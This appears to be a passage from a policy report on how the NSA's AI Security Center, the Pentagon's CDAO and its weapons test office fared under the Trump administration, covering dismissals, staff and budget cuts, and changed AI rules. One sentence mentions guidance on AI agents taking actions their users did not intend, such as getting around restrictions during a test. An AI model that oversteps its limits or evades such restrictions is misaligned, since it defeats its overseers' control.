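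Judging by their subjects, though, none of these documents would have embarrassed the administration. Most give technical advice to people who run AI systems, and the September advisory accused Chinese companies of exploiting American ones. Like CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, they therefore provide little evidence about independence.

Much less is public about the center's leadership and size. Tahira Mammen, a mathematician who joined the NSA in 2005, became its acting chief in December 2023, according to *Tahira Mammen*, a biography published by INSA, an association of intelligence officials and contractors. By September 2024, the NSA was calling her "chief". It is unclear whether she still holds the post. The NSA classifies its staffing, so outsiders might not know if the center had doubled or halved in size since 2024.

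The center's stated mission has hardly changed since Nakasone announced it in 2023. It still promotes the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems and among military suppliers. The 2026 renaming looks mostly like a change of vocabulary. The agency's web page now refers to "decades-long SI expertise", where SI stands for super intelligence, which suggests that someone replaced "AI" with "SI".

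The October 2026 guidance is the best sign of a wider remit. It deals with AI agents that take significant actions their users didn't intend, such as getting around restrictions during a test. AI safety researchers have long worried about this kind of failure, which can happen without a thief or hacker. The NSA's center and its civilian counterpart gave this advice jointly.

The AI Security Center may face a larger change. In September 2026 the NSA's new director, General Joshua Rudd, began to replace the agency's directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that each would have its own chief and that Rudd had allowed 30 days for the change. The future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center,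 was still undecided. The AI Security Center was still issuing guidance under its own name on 20 October, after the 30 days had passed, but it could still become part of the new AI or cybersecurity center.

Matishak's sources say Rudd wants the reorganization to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, so there is no reason to see it as an attack on the AI work. The NSA had begun an earlier reorganization, called EVO25, around the time Trump returned to office. Many saw EVO25 as a way to keep DOGE from imposing its own plan, and the agency eventually dropped it.

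### The dismissals of 2025

On 2 April 2025 the far-right activist Laura Loomer met Trump in the Oval Office. She gave him printed files on officials at the NSA and several other agencies whom she considered disloyal, ABC News reported. The next day Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who headed both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. Haugh had served just over a year of a traditionally three-year term, according to The Record's *Haugh fired from leadership of NSA, Cyber Command*.

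Haugh's civilian deputy, Wendy Noble, was removed from her post the same day. Early reports said she had been fired, but four people told The Record that she was being reassigned to a job in the Pentagon's intelligence office.

The administration never gave a public reason for firing Haugh. A Pentagon spokesman thanked him for "decades of service" and the White House did not respond to questions, according to CBS News' *Gen. Timothy Haugh, head of NSA and Cyber Command, is fired*. Trump acknowledged that Loomer had made recommendations but insisted that he made such decisions himself, according to *National Security Agency chief fired as Trump ousts another top military officer* (2025), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public.

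Loomer wrote that Haugh and Noble had been disloyal to Trump, that Noble had promoted diversity programs, and that General Mark Milley had "hand picked" Haugh. Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had publicly fallen out with Trump. Loomer offered no evidence of disloyalty, and her point about Milley is weak because recommending officers for senior posts was part of his job, as Michigan Public noted.

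Loomer's influence is harder to judge. She had an obvious interest in claiming credit, but a senior intelligence official and another source told CBS News that she did play a role, and the timing fits. The network's sources said other people around Trump had also pushed for Haugh's removal, and that his supposed closeness to Milley counted against him. Loomer may have tipped a decision that others already favored.

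The NSA and Cyber Command did not split after Trump fired the man who led both in April 2025, and Rudd took over both organizations in March 2026. This weakens a less personal explanation for the firing, that it may have been a first step toward separating the two. Trump had nearly done so at the end of his first term.

Lawfare's *MAGA's NSA Purge Will Get Messy* called Haugh's dismissal politically motivated and predicted extreme damage to the agencies and to their relations with allies. The claim about motive is well supported. The prediction is difficult to check, but cooperation on AI security continued. Australia's cyber agency and the NSA kept publishing guidance together, and in June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement on AI and cyber risk. These public documents are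 weak evidence of good relations, because they don't show how freely the allies share intelligence.

The NSA next lost its top lawyer, April Falcon Doss. She had spent 13 years at the agency before joining the Democratic staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, where she worked on its investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. She returned to the NSA as general counsel in 2022. On 23 July 2025 the Daily Wire, a conservative website, published an article about her Senate work and her past comments on Trump, and Loomer promoted it the same day. Doss had been removed by that Friday. Loomer said she had "flagged it for the right people", according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA general counsel removed as Laura Loomer cites involvement* (2025).

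Officials did not explain why the NSA's general counsel was removed. The NSA sent reporters to the Pentagon, which sent them back to the NSA. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed a "politically motivated smear campaign". The general counsel's job is to keep the agency's surveillance and hacking within the law, so removing her for her politics would also threaten that legal check.

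The post had been politically contested before. In the last days of Trump's first term, Nakasone received orders to install Michael Ellis, a political appointee, as general counsel. He complied and then put Ellis on leave. Ellis resigned in April 2021, and a Defense Department investigation later found no improper influence in his hiring but judged that Nakasone was justified in putting him on leave. Nakasone could resist because the administration that wanted Ellis was about to leave office, an advantage that nobody at the NSA had in July 2025.

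### The loss of Vinh Nguyen

The removal with the clearest link to AI was that of Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA who was its Chief Responsible AI Officer in 2024. On 19 August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that 37 current and former officials were losing their security clearances on Trump's orders. Nguyen was on the list and lost his job.

Barnes and Haberman, in the New York Times, described Nguyen as a gifted mathematician who had been working on AI projects for the agency. Former officials told them his departure could set back the government's development of important technologies. An article in RealClearInvestigations had noted that he worked for the Director of National Intelligence when the agencies were assessing Russian interference in the 2016 election, and Sebastian Gorka, a Trump official, had drawn attention to the article on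 social media. According to The Daily Beast's account of a later Times report, Lieutenant General William Hartman, the NSA's acting director, personally asked Gabbard to spare Nguyen, and she refused.

Gabbard gave reasons, unlike the Pentagon in Haugh's case. She called a clearance "a privilege, not a right" and accused officials of putting their own interests ahead of the public's. Her memo listed the politicization of intelligence, failure to protect classified information, and poor analytic standards, as House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) recounted in a letter to her. But she accused the 37 of "some or all" of this conduct, so it is unclear which of it she was accusing Nguyen of.

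Nguyen's case suggests that national security status does not always protect AI specialists. NSA staff need a clearance to do their jobs, and the executive branch can revoke it. This gave Nguyen's opponents a means of removing him that they would not have had against a civilian agency scientist whose job required no clearance.

### Eleven months under an acting director

Hartman, who had been Haugh's deputy at Cyber Command, ran both organizations from April 2025 but never got the permanent job. The Pentagon first chose another general, Richard Angle, but the White House decided not to nominate him, The Record reported. The White House later planned to nominate Hartman, who had admirers in both parties, but dropped that plan too.

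The administration also struggled to fill the deputy director's post. In August it picked Joe Francescon. Loomer, who had earlier attacked Biden's appointees, criticized the choice, and months later Francescon had still not started. Sheila Thomas, who had been filling in since Noble's removal, was due to retire at the end of December, according to Matishak. The NSA eventually announced that Tim Kosiba, who had worked there before, would be its deputy director. He started in January 2026, and the Senate confirmed Rudd in March.

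Vacancies had opened lower down as well. The head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate retired in mid-2025, and the agency did not choose a permanent successor until June 2026, when it also picked a new head for the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The AI Security Center therefore spent much of this period with temporary leaders above it, but it published or contributed to at least four of the documents in the table before those appointments.

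Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* quotes a person familiar with the agency as saying morale had been "rather depressed" for months. The NSA had also stopped recruiting for a program that brings in new law graduates, and a government shutdown had sent some of its staff home. Most of these accounts came from anonymous sources, several of them former officials. An NSA spokesperson responded that the agency was "unwavering in our Signals Intelligence and Cybersecurity missions", a statement that does not address the vacancies or morale.

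### How many people left the NSA

In May 2025, The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* reported that the agency had orders to cut 8% of its civilian workforce, or 1,500 to 2,000 positions. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* reported that by around the end of the year the agency had reached its goal of about 2,000 departures, and put its size at around 39,000 people.

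Each of these numbers has problems:

- The 8% was a target set in advance, and it applied to a classified total. It is also easy to confuse with the Pentagon's plan to reduce its budget by 8% a year for five years, to which one of The Record's sources linked it.
- The 2,000 comes from three anonymous people, and the NSA would not comment. It mixes dismissals, ordinary resignations and deferred resignations, and it does not subtract any new hires.
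- The 39,000 comes from a 2024 document on a State of Maryland website, not from the NSA. It includes military personnel, whom the cuts did not cover.

Losing 2,000 civilians cut the NSA's civilian workforce by roughly 8 to 11%, if The Record's anonymously sourced figures are right. Those figures put 1,500 to 2,000 positions at 8% of the civilian workforce, which implies a total of roughly 19,000 to 25,000 civilians. Dividing 2,000 by the whole workforce of 39,000 gives about 5%, which is too low because the cuts fell on civilians.

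The federal civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth in 2025, so the NSA seems to have lost about the same share of its civilians as the average agency. Its 8% target was at the top of the 5 to 8% range that the Pentagon had announced for its civilian workforce. Nextgov/FCW called the reduction historic for the NSA.

The Brennan Center's judgment that the NSA was "largely spared" steep cuts is therefore fair only by comparison with the worst cases, such as CISA, which lost a third of its staff, and NIST, which lost about a fifth. There is little sign that the NSA was treated better than the rest of the government because of its national security mission.

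The other half of the Center's judgment, that the NSA went through a political purge of its leaders, is better supported. Haugh, Noble, Doss and Nguyen all lost their posts in less than five months. Critics had publicly attacked Haugh, Noble and Doss over their loyalty or their politics, and Nguyen over his link to the 2016 assessments. But "purge" does not describe every departure. The Record reported a rumor that about 100 senior executives were leaving through the buyout offers, and some of them may have been ready to retire. The NSA's leadership still fared worse than that of the civilian AI Safety Institute, which Elizabeth Kelly appears to have left of her own accord.

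The way the NSA made its cuts may have helped the AI Security Center. One source told The Record that the agency had avoided mass firings and concentrated on senior people near the end of their careers, to keep its recent hires. At NIST, recent hires were the ones who faced dismissal. If the source is right, a new unit was safer at the NSA because its managers chose to make cuts this way, though they could have chosen differently. Nguyen's case shows that they could not protect everyone they wanted to keep.

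### New duties in June 2026

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 made the NSA jointly responsible for classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The Brennan Center pointed out that the order did not explain how the agency would staff or fund the tests. By late August, the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

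Its influence may go further than the public rules suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the agency was examining unreleased models more closely than outsiders knew, and occasionally slowing them down. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reported the NSA's reply that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was working with AI companies to protect them from foreign spies. In the passages Lotz quoted, the agency did not deny examining the models.

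## The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office

The Trump administration wanted the military to adopt AI faster, which was already the job of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The office therefore had the president's support as well as national security status. After January 2025, its mission expanded and the Pentagon requested more money for AI. Within a year, however, CDAO had lost many senior staff and the first permanent chief the new administration appointed, and it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary.

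### What the office was built from

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered CDAO's creation in December 2021. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*, the office merged four organizations: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which developed AI for military use; the Defense Digital Service, a team that builds software quickly in a crisis; the Office of the Chief Data Officer; and Advana, a platform for analyzing the department's data. CDAO could set policy, do research and buy technology, functions that the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025).

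CDAO also had a firmer legal basis than the AI Safety Institute. The Pentagon set up the JAIC under the defense authorization act for 2019, and Hicks made CDAO its successor under the same provision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). But the law did not specify whom the office should report to. The JAIC began in 2018 under the department's chief information officer, and Hicks decided that CDAO should report to the deputy secretary to give it more power.

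The main branches in the table come from CDAO's organization chart of 13 February 2025 (CDAO, 2025). The right-hand column is based on DefenseScoop's reporting and on *Leadership*, a 2026 list on CDAO's website.

| Branch in February 2025 | Work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled Capabilities | Shared data platforms and analytics | The head of mission analytics left by May 2025 |
| Advanced C2 Accelerator | Software for command and control | Its head left by May 2025 |
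| Acquisition and Assurance | Buying AI and checking that it works | Its acting head left by May 2025, and the 2026 list has no such post |
| Policy | Strategy, governance, foreign partners and, apparently, responsible AI | The post of deputy for policy survived, but the 2026 list has no responsible AI post |
| Chief Technology Officer | Technical direction | CDAO abolished the directorate in 2025 |
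| Defense Digital Services | Rapid software help | The director and her team left by May 2025 |

### The departures of spring 2025

CDAO's second permanent head, Radha Plumb, left in January 2025. Douglas Matty, who had run the Army's AI task force, replaced her in April. By May, current and former officials had told DefenseScoop of an exodus from the office, and one called the organization "clearly in crisis". The Pentagon had not publicly named replacements for those who had left, and it was unclear who led CDAO's work on algorithmic warfare and Advana.

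The number of people who left CDAO is not known. The office would not disclose how many had taken the administration's offers to resign, and the Pentagon gave only a department-wide figure of about 22,000 people approved for the first round of deferred resignation. The officials who spoke of a crisis were anonymous, but the named departures support their account. So does Emil Michael, who became under secretary for research and engineering in May and went on to oversee CDAO. He said in December that "a lot of the good talent left", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*.

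Michael thought people had left because the office wasn't turning its work into usable tools. This explanation suits him, since it puts the blame on whoever ran CDAO before he arrived. The officials who spoke in May mentioned other causes, including the workforce cuts and talk of merging CDAO with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military. DOGE staff had also been phoning current and former employees to ask about CDAO's leadership and culture. Michael added that AI specialists can earn far more in private industry, which must have made leaving easier. In none of these accounts did anyone lose a job for disloyalty, as the NSA's leaders did.

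The CDAO then eliminated its chief technology officer's directorate. In fiscal 2026 budget papers, which the Pentagon released in June 2025, officials wrote that the post "no longer exists or manages resources". A CDAO official told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*) that the change would have little effect because every other directorate had its own technical staff. That may be true, but the directorate had been allocated more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, and the official would not say where its people, duties or money had gone.

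### The order of 14 August and a new set of leaders

On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, who had succeeded Hicks as deputy secretary, placed CDAO under Michael. Feinberg wanted research, engineering and deployment under one official. He gave Michael 60 days to produce an AI strategy for the whole department, three months to suggest changes to CDAO's charter, and 120 days to recommend what to do with Advana and the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence and battlefield data for commanders. CDAO (2025) presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan.

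Matty left in December, after about eight months, to work on Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense system. The move doesn't look like a punishment, since Golden Dome is one of the president's favorite projects. Matty's deputy, Andrew Mapes, filled in until January 2026, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth appointed Cameron Stanley. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services and had earlier led Project Maven, the military's pioneering AI program. He was CDAO's fourth permanent head in under four years.

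DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026) reported that Hegseth said many members of Stanley's team had given up lucrative careers at companies such as Palantir and Meta. According to the biographies in CDAO's list of nine leaders, two of the deputies had worked for Palantir, and the chief of staff had been chief of staff at DOGE. Only Liz Chirico and David Jin had clearly risen from other posts inside CDAO.

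In the same January announcement, Hegseth grouped CDAO with DIU and four other organizations under Michael. DIU's director kept the right to report directly to the secretary because Congress had written that right into the defense authorization act for 2024. CDAO also had a basis in statute, but a statute protects only the arrangements it specifies, and CDAO's didn't include a right to report directly to the secretary.

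### Demotion or acceleration?

The Congressional Research Service called the August order "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the JAIC, told Breaking Defense that moving the office down would send the whole military a clear message that AI "isn't a priority." He also worried about CDAO's ties to the combatant commands, which run military operations and had been trying out its tools. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, thought the move could work only if the armed services had already built enough momentum of their own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* objected that putting CDAO in the research branch reinforced the view that military AI was still a research project.

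The critics could also point to DIU, which had once reported to the research under secretary. Senior defense officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence".

Officials replied that the move shortened the path from laboratory to battlefield. Mapes told Federal News Network, for *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), that CDAO no longer had to run its own business office and could focus on delivering AI. He thought the move had made AI "more prominent".

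The record since then is better for the officials than the critics expected. In December 2025, less than four months after the order, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its personnel access to commercial AI models. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had 1.7 million users by July 2026. Hegseth made it one of seven "pace-setting projects" he assigned to CDAO in January 2026. The others include testing new ways to fight with AI and putting AI agents into command systems. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that he also told CDAO to act as a "wartime CDAO". Hegseth expects Michael to report to him every day, so the office's new boss has regular access to the secretary.

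Still, the launch of GenAI.mil mostly shows that the Pentagon can buy and connect a commercial product quickly, since its first model, Google's Gemini, already existed. By May 2026 it was the only one of the seven projects that Federal News Network described as rolled out, and CDAO had only recently invited companies to submit proposals for another. The strategy also seems to have come late. Feinberg's deadline was mid-October 2025, but the memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, is dated 9 January, though Michael may have delivered a draft on time.

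Maven partly tests Horowitz's point about momentum. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its use surged across the military in 2026, largely because Pentagon leaders had ordered that it become a program of record, meaning one with a lasting place in the budget. So the critics seem right that AI needed support from senior leaders, but wrong to assume that this support would end once CDAO moved down the hierarchy. CDAO did lose standing, since its head used to take priorities straight to the deputy secretary and now has to persuade Michael first.

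### What became of the responsible AI staff

At the start of 2025, CDAO had a Responsible AI Division, which led the department's work on responsible AI and on AI assurance (showing that a system is safe and does what it should). According to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a private website's summary of official budget papers, the division built a toolkit for checking AI projects, including autonomous weapons, and supported a program of attack tests on frontier models. It also co-chaired a NATO group on AI assurance and led a working group that recommended ways for federal agencies to manage AI risks.

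All this cost very little by Pentagon standards. The division's budget line was $13.0 million in fiscal 2024 and $9.3 million in 2025. The administration requested nothing for 2026. According to the summary, responsible AI work was being "consolidated and realigned".

The work may have continued despite the zero on one budget line. The same summary lists goals for 2026, including more trials of the toolkit and the transfer of some of the division's work to other parts of CDAO. Some money may have moved as well. CDAO's main research line kept $9.2 million in 2026, almost exactly what the division had received the year before, though that could be a coincidence. In December 2025, CDAO's website still listed responsible AI among the foundations of AI adoption.

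The policy changed a month later. The January strategy has a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and it does not mention ethical use, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth defined responsible AI as AI that is "objectively truthful", secure and lawful. He ordered CDAO to write benchmarks for models' objectivity, which would become a main criterion for buying them. Writing these benchmarks would still require people who know how to evaluate models, though they would be looking for different faults.

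Hegseth also listed testing and evaluation among the areas where barriers were slowing AI down. He set up a "SWAT team" under Michael to remove such barriers, with authority to waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Much of what the Responsible AI Division produced was guidance, toolkits and templates, and the team can set aside any guidance that Congress hasn't written into law.

It is unclear where the division's staff went, but the career of one person from the assurance side is public. David Jin led AI Assessment and Assurance at CDAO, where he developed the Pentagon's approach to evaluating large language models. He then led the rollout of GenAI.mil and later became acting deputy for CDAO's enterprise work, which includes AI tools for the department's civilians and contractors. His move is consistent with CDAO having absorbed its assurance experts into product teams, but one person's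 career can't show what happened to the rest of the staff.

If that is what happened, the Pentagon kept some of the expertise but lost most of its independence. A tester on a product team answers to a manager who wants the product released. The Pentagon test office might have provided a check from outside CDAO, but it had been cut by about three-quarters. The responsible AI staff never had much power to stop a project, but having their own division, budget and channels to other agencies and allies made their objections harder to ignore.

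### Budgets for 2025 to 2027

CDAO's money is spread over several budget lines, and the Pentagon has moved programs between them. The table shows funding, in millions of dollars, for the research lines that can be tied to CDAO with some confidence. Each US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Research line | 2025 | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CDAO line | 371.8 (requested) | 9.2 | 9.2 |
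| Alpha-1, shared tools for developing AI | Part of the main line | 441.8 | 401.6 |
| Responsible AI | 9.3 (enacted) | 0 | None listed |

The main line's apparent collapse in 2026 is almost certainly a change in bookkeeping. Alpha-1 was one of the programs that the main line used to fund, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, and in 2026 it got its own line, which was bigger than the entire old one. Together the two lines received $410.7 million for 2026, about 10% more than the 2025 request but a third less than the $615.2 million that HigherGov lists for 2024. The Biden administration proposed the drop between 2024 and 2025, so it isn't evidence of how Trump's officials treated the office.

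Much of the $340 million once allocated to the chief technology officer's directorate was probably also moved to other managers rather than cut, because the research total would otherwise be hard to explain.

Congress gave Alpha-1 $40 million less than the Pentagon had requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* shows a cut of $61.0 million for "insufficient information", partly offset by $15 million for an autonomy platform and $5.7 million for preparing data for AI. Congress gave the same reason for cutting several other Pentagon programs that year, including one for high-energy lasers, so the problem probably wasn't specific to CDAO, such as trouble justifying its budget with so many managers missing.

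There is no reliable total for the office's funding. *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25* (Martin, 2025) puts its 2025 funding at $139.9 million, well under half of the request for the main research line alone, so this figure probably covers a single account. Two other large lines for 2026 may also fund CDAO's work, at least in part. Congress provided $392.8 million for enterprise platforms and $297.8 million for joint command and control, which received another $275 million from a separate spending law.

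The available figures for fiscal 2027 cover the whole department. The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to MeriTalk, of which $46 billion would go toward a "sovereign AI arsenal" over several years. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related network, and $2.2 billion for AI research. More than $1.5 billion would go toward giving more people access to Maven, according to PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027*.

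CDAO runs Maven, so the Maven money comes closest to being its own, but the request covers licenses and support at military headquarters, not CDAO's staff. These were only requests, and the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had not passed a 2027 defense spending bill by mid-2026.

### Continuity of what?

CDAO still exists and has more to do than in 2024. Its research funding has stayed roughly level, while the Pentagon's wider spending on AI is set to rise sharply. The mission on its website is recognizably the same, although CDAO now promises "beating bureaucracy" in *Organization*.

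This is better evidence that the administration favored some of the office's work than that the office was insulated from politics. The responsible AI staff worked in the same office as the people who ran Maven and Advana, so national security status can't explain why the administration expanded the work it liked but stopped requesting money for the division whose job was to add caution. The administration's favor also did little for employees, who left in large numbers even though the president wanted more of what they produced.

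When the Pentagon renamed CDAO in November 2026, Stanley said that its programs and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". But it became harder for outsiders to find out who was running them. The office's website had named nine leaders earlier in the year, and Vincent found that it now named only Stanley and Mapes. An anonymous source told her that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven program and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who had replaced Solsbury. Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer of the department, told Vincent that who runs a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail", even though reorganizations are normal.

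## Weapons testing and the rules on national security AI

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the elimination of about three-quarters of the civilian posts in the Pentagon's test office. Unlike CDAO's responsible AI staff, the office is guaranteed a place in the Pentagon by law, which also has it report directly to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. The order is therefore evidence against the idea that national security status protects safety work.

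### What the test office does

Senators voted 91 to 5 to create the testing office after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of both armed services committees (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The office oversees operational tests, which check whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which check how lethal it is and how well it survives attack. Specialists called action officers follow the weapon programs on an oversight list, and the office reports its findings every year.

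The office evaluates whole weapon systems, whereas the AI Safety Institute tested AI models. If a drone uses AI to recognize targets, the testers need to know whether the drone works in the field and have little reason to ask what else its model could do. They may still be the last people without a stake in a weapon's success to check its AI for faults before troops use it, but they can check only the programs on their list.

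### Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025

Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also appointed a new leader and ended all contractor support within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

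The size of the cut depends on who is counted. A defense official told reporters that the Pentagon's testing office had 94 people before the order (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later found a larger civilian staff (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

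| What is counted | Before | Limit under the order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts (GAO) | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts that were filled (GAO) | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilians and military personnel (defense official) | 94 | 46 | 51% |

GAO's figures are probably better, because its auditors examined the office's own staffing data. It is unclear why the official counted only 82 civilians. His total also makes the cut look smaller because it includes the military staff, whose number was due to rise from 12 to 15. But GAO's figures have a gap too, since the breakdown by area in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 posts for May 2025, possibly because it leaves out units that the office abolished.

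None of these counts includes the contractors, who numbered between 100 and 200 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Much of the office's money went to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supplied analysts and managed the test data. The magazine reported that the office had spent about $388.8 million so far in fiscal 2025, so saving $300 million is at least arithmetically possible. But the Pentagon had published no analysis to support the savings figure, and in August 2026 members of Congress were still asking who had produced it. The Pentagon had acknowledged a year earlier that DOGE took part in the internal review.

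The problem was more likely the testers' function than their loyalty. Independent testers can delay delivery by showing that a weapon isn't ready. In November 2025 Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying and said, "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle." He was willing to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk of troops going without them. There is no public sign that anyone accused the testers of disloyalty, as Laura Loomer had accused the NSA's leaders.

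Hegseth targeted "non-statutory" functions, much as Trump had in his February layoffs order. He could not abolish the office, because Congress had created it, but the statute evidently let him decide how many people would do the work. A former Trump official doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could carry out all the duties the law requires.

### What happened to the testing

The office issued six layoff notices between June and October 2025, before a spending law paused layoffs across the government. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the number of civilian posts had recovered to 45 by September 2025. GAO's figure for January 2026 was also 45, 64% below the original 126.

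The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs to 173 in fiscal 2025, after holding between 237 and 266 in each of the four previous fiscal years. Not all of the drop was due to the staff cuts, since some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled. In other cases, the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee a program, and it is hard to tell how much the staff shortage influenced those decisions.

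The office covered especially few programs on the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons, the "middle tier of acquisition". By February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programs. Action officers told GAO that the military services could use the fast track to avoid some of the tests required by law. AI-enabled systems seem natural candidates for it, because software changes quickly and the administration wants AI in the field soon.

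Under Hegseth's order, the office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which was probably the most natural home for general work on testing AI. It set up new units for cyber and space, and these regained staff faster than most of the office. The cyber program went from ten posts to five and then back to nine. The office still had technical staff, but apparently no unit dedicated to emerging technologies.

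The loss of its senior deputies matters more for the office's insulation from political pressure. They had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped when they had to give the services bad news. GAO also found that they had kept the office running steadily from one administration to the next. Lower-ranking action officers took over these roles on top of their existing work. The director told GAO that he was trying to make the deputy jobs senior supervisory posts again, though below their old rank.

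GAO concluded that the office could no longer oversee weapons as widely or as deeply as before. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they didn't know, such as electronic warfare. They also lost access for about two months to the test data the contractor managed. Some of this evidence comes from the action officers, who had an obvious interest in objecting to the cuts, but the shrinking list and the lost posts are documented. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed.

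### Objections in Congress

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". Warren and Representative Donald Norcross warned that it put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that the savings would eventually be tiny compared with the money wasted on faulty weapons. That is plausible, since a fault usually costs more to fix once a weapon is in production, but nobody can yet measure the loss.

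The public critics were mostly Democrats, but the Republican-controlled Congress also acted. In the defense authorization act for 2026, it required the Secretary of Defense to request enough money each year for the office to do its job, though it did not restore the office's staff. Legislators also asked for a report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of passing the 2026 appropriations act. The office had not delivered the report by May 2026.

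By 31 July 2026, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth in August could not identify any reason the Pentagon had given. The law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of any classified report, and the missing reports had been unclassified from the start. CAISI and the NSA's AI Security Center kept publishing after January 2025, but neither was responsible for regularly telling the public which American weapons don't work.

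### Sixteen months under Biden's memorandum

The rules on national security AI lasted longer than the test office's staff. Biden's NSM-25 stayed in force until 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months after Trump rescinded its civilian counterpart, Executive Order 14110. Trump's National Security Advisor was due to finish reviewing the memorandum by early March 2025, but there is no public record of what he recommended.

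It is also unclear whether agencies followed NSM-25 in the meantime. The TRAINS taskforce, which carried out part of it, was still working in May 2026. But by then the Pentagon had stopped requesting money for its Responsible AI Division, and Hegseth had issued an AI strategy that did not mention ethical use. Some agencies probably followed the parts that suited them. An administration has little reason to revoke a memorandum if officials can ignore it, so the sixteen months it stayed in place are weak evidence that security status protected the rules.

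### NSM-25 and NSPM-11 compared

Trump replaced Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The table compares the main provisions of the two memoranda and the framework of detailed rules that accompanied Biden's.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Use AI for national security while fostering its safety, security and trustworthiness | Speed up adoption, with assurance and accountability |
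| Limits on use | A list of prohibited uses, and extra scrutiny for high-impact ones | No detailed list, but bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Managing risk | Minimum practices for agencies | A new governance policy within 90 days and a joint risk strategy within 120 |
| Testing | Voluntary testing of frontier models through NIST | Standard test methods from the Pentagon, through the NSA, and from the Director of National Intelligence |
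| Responsibility | Humans remain accountable | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable within the chain of command |
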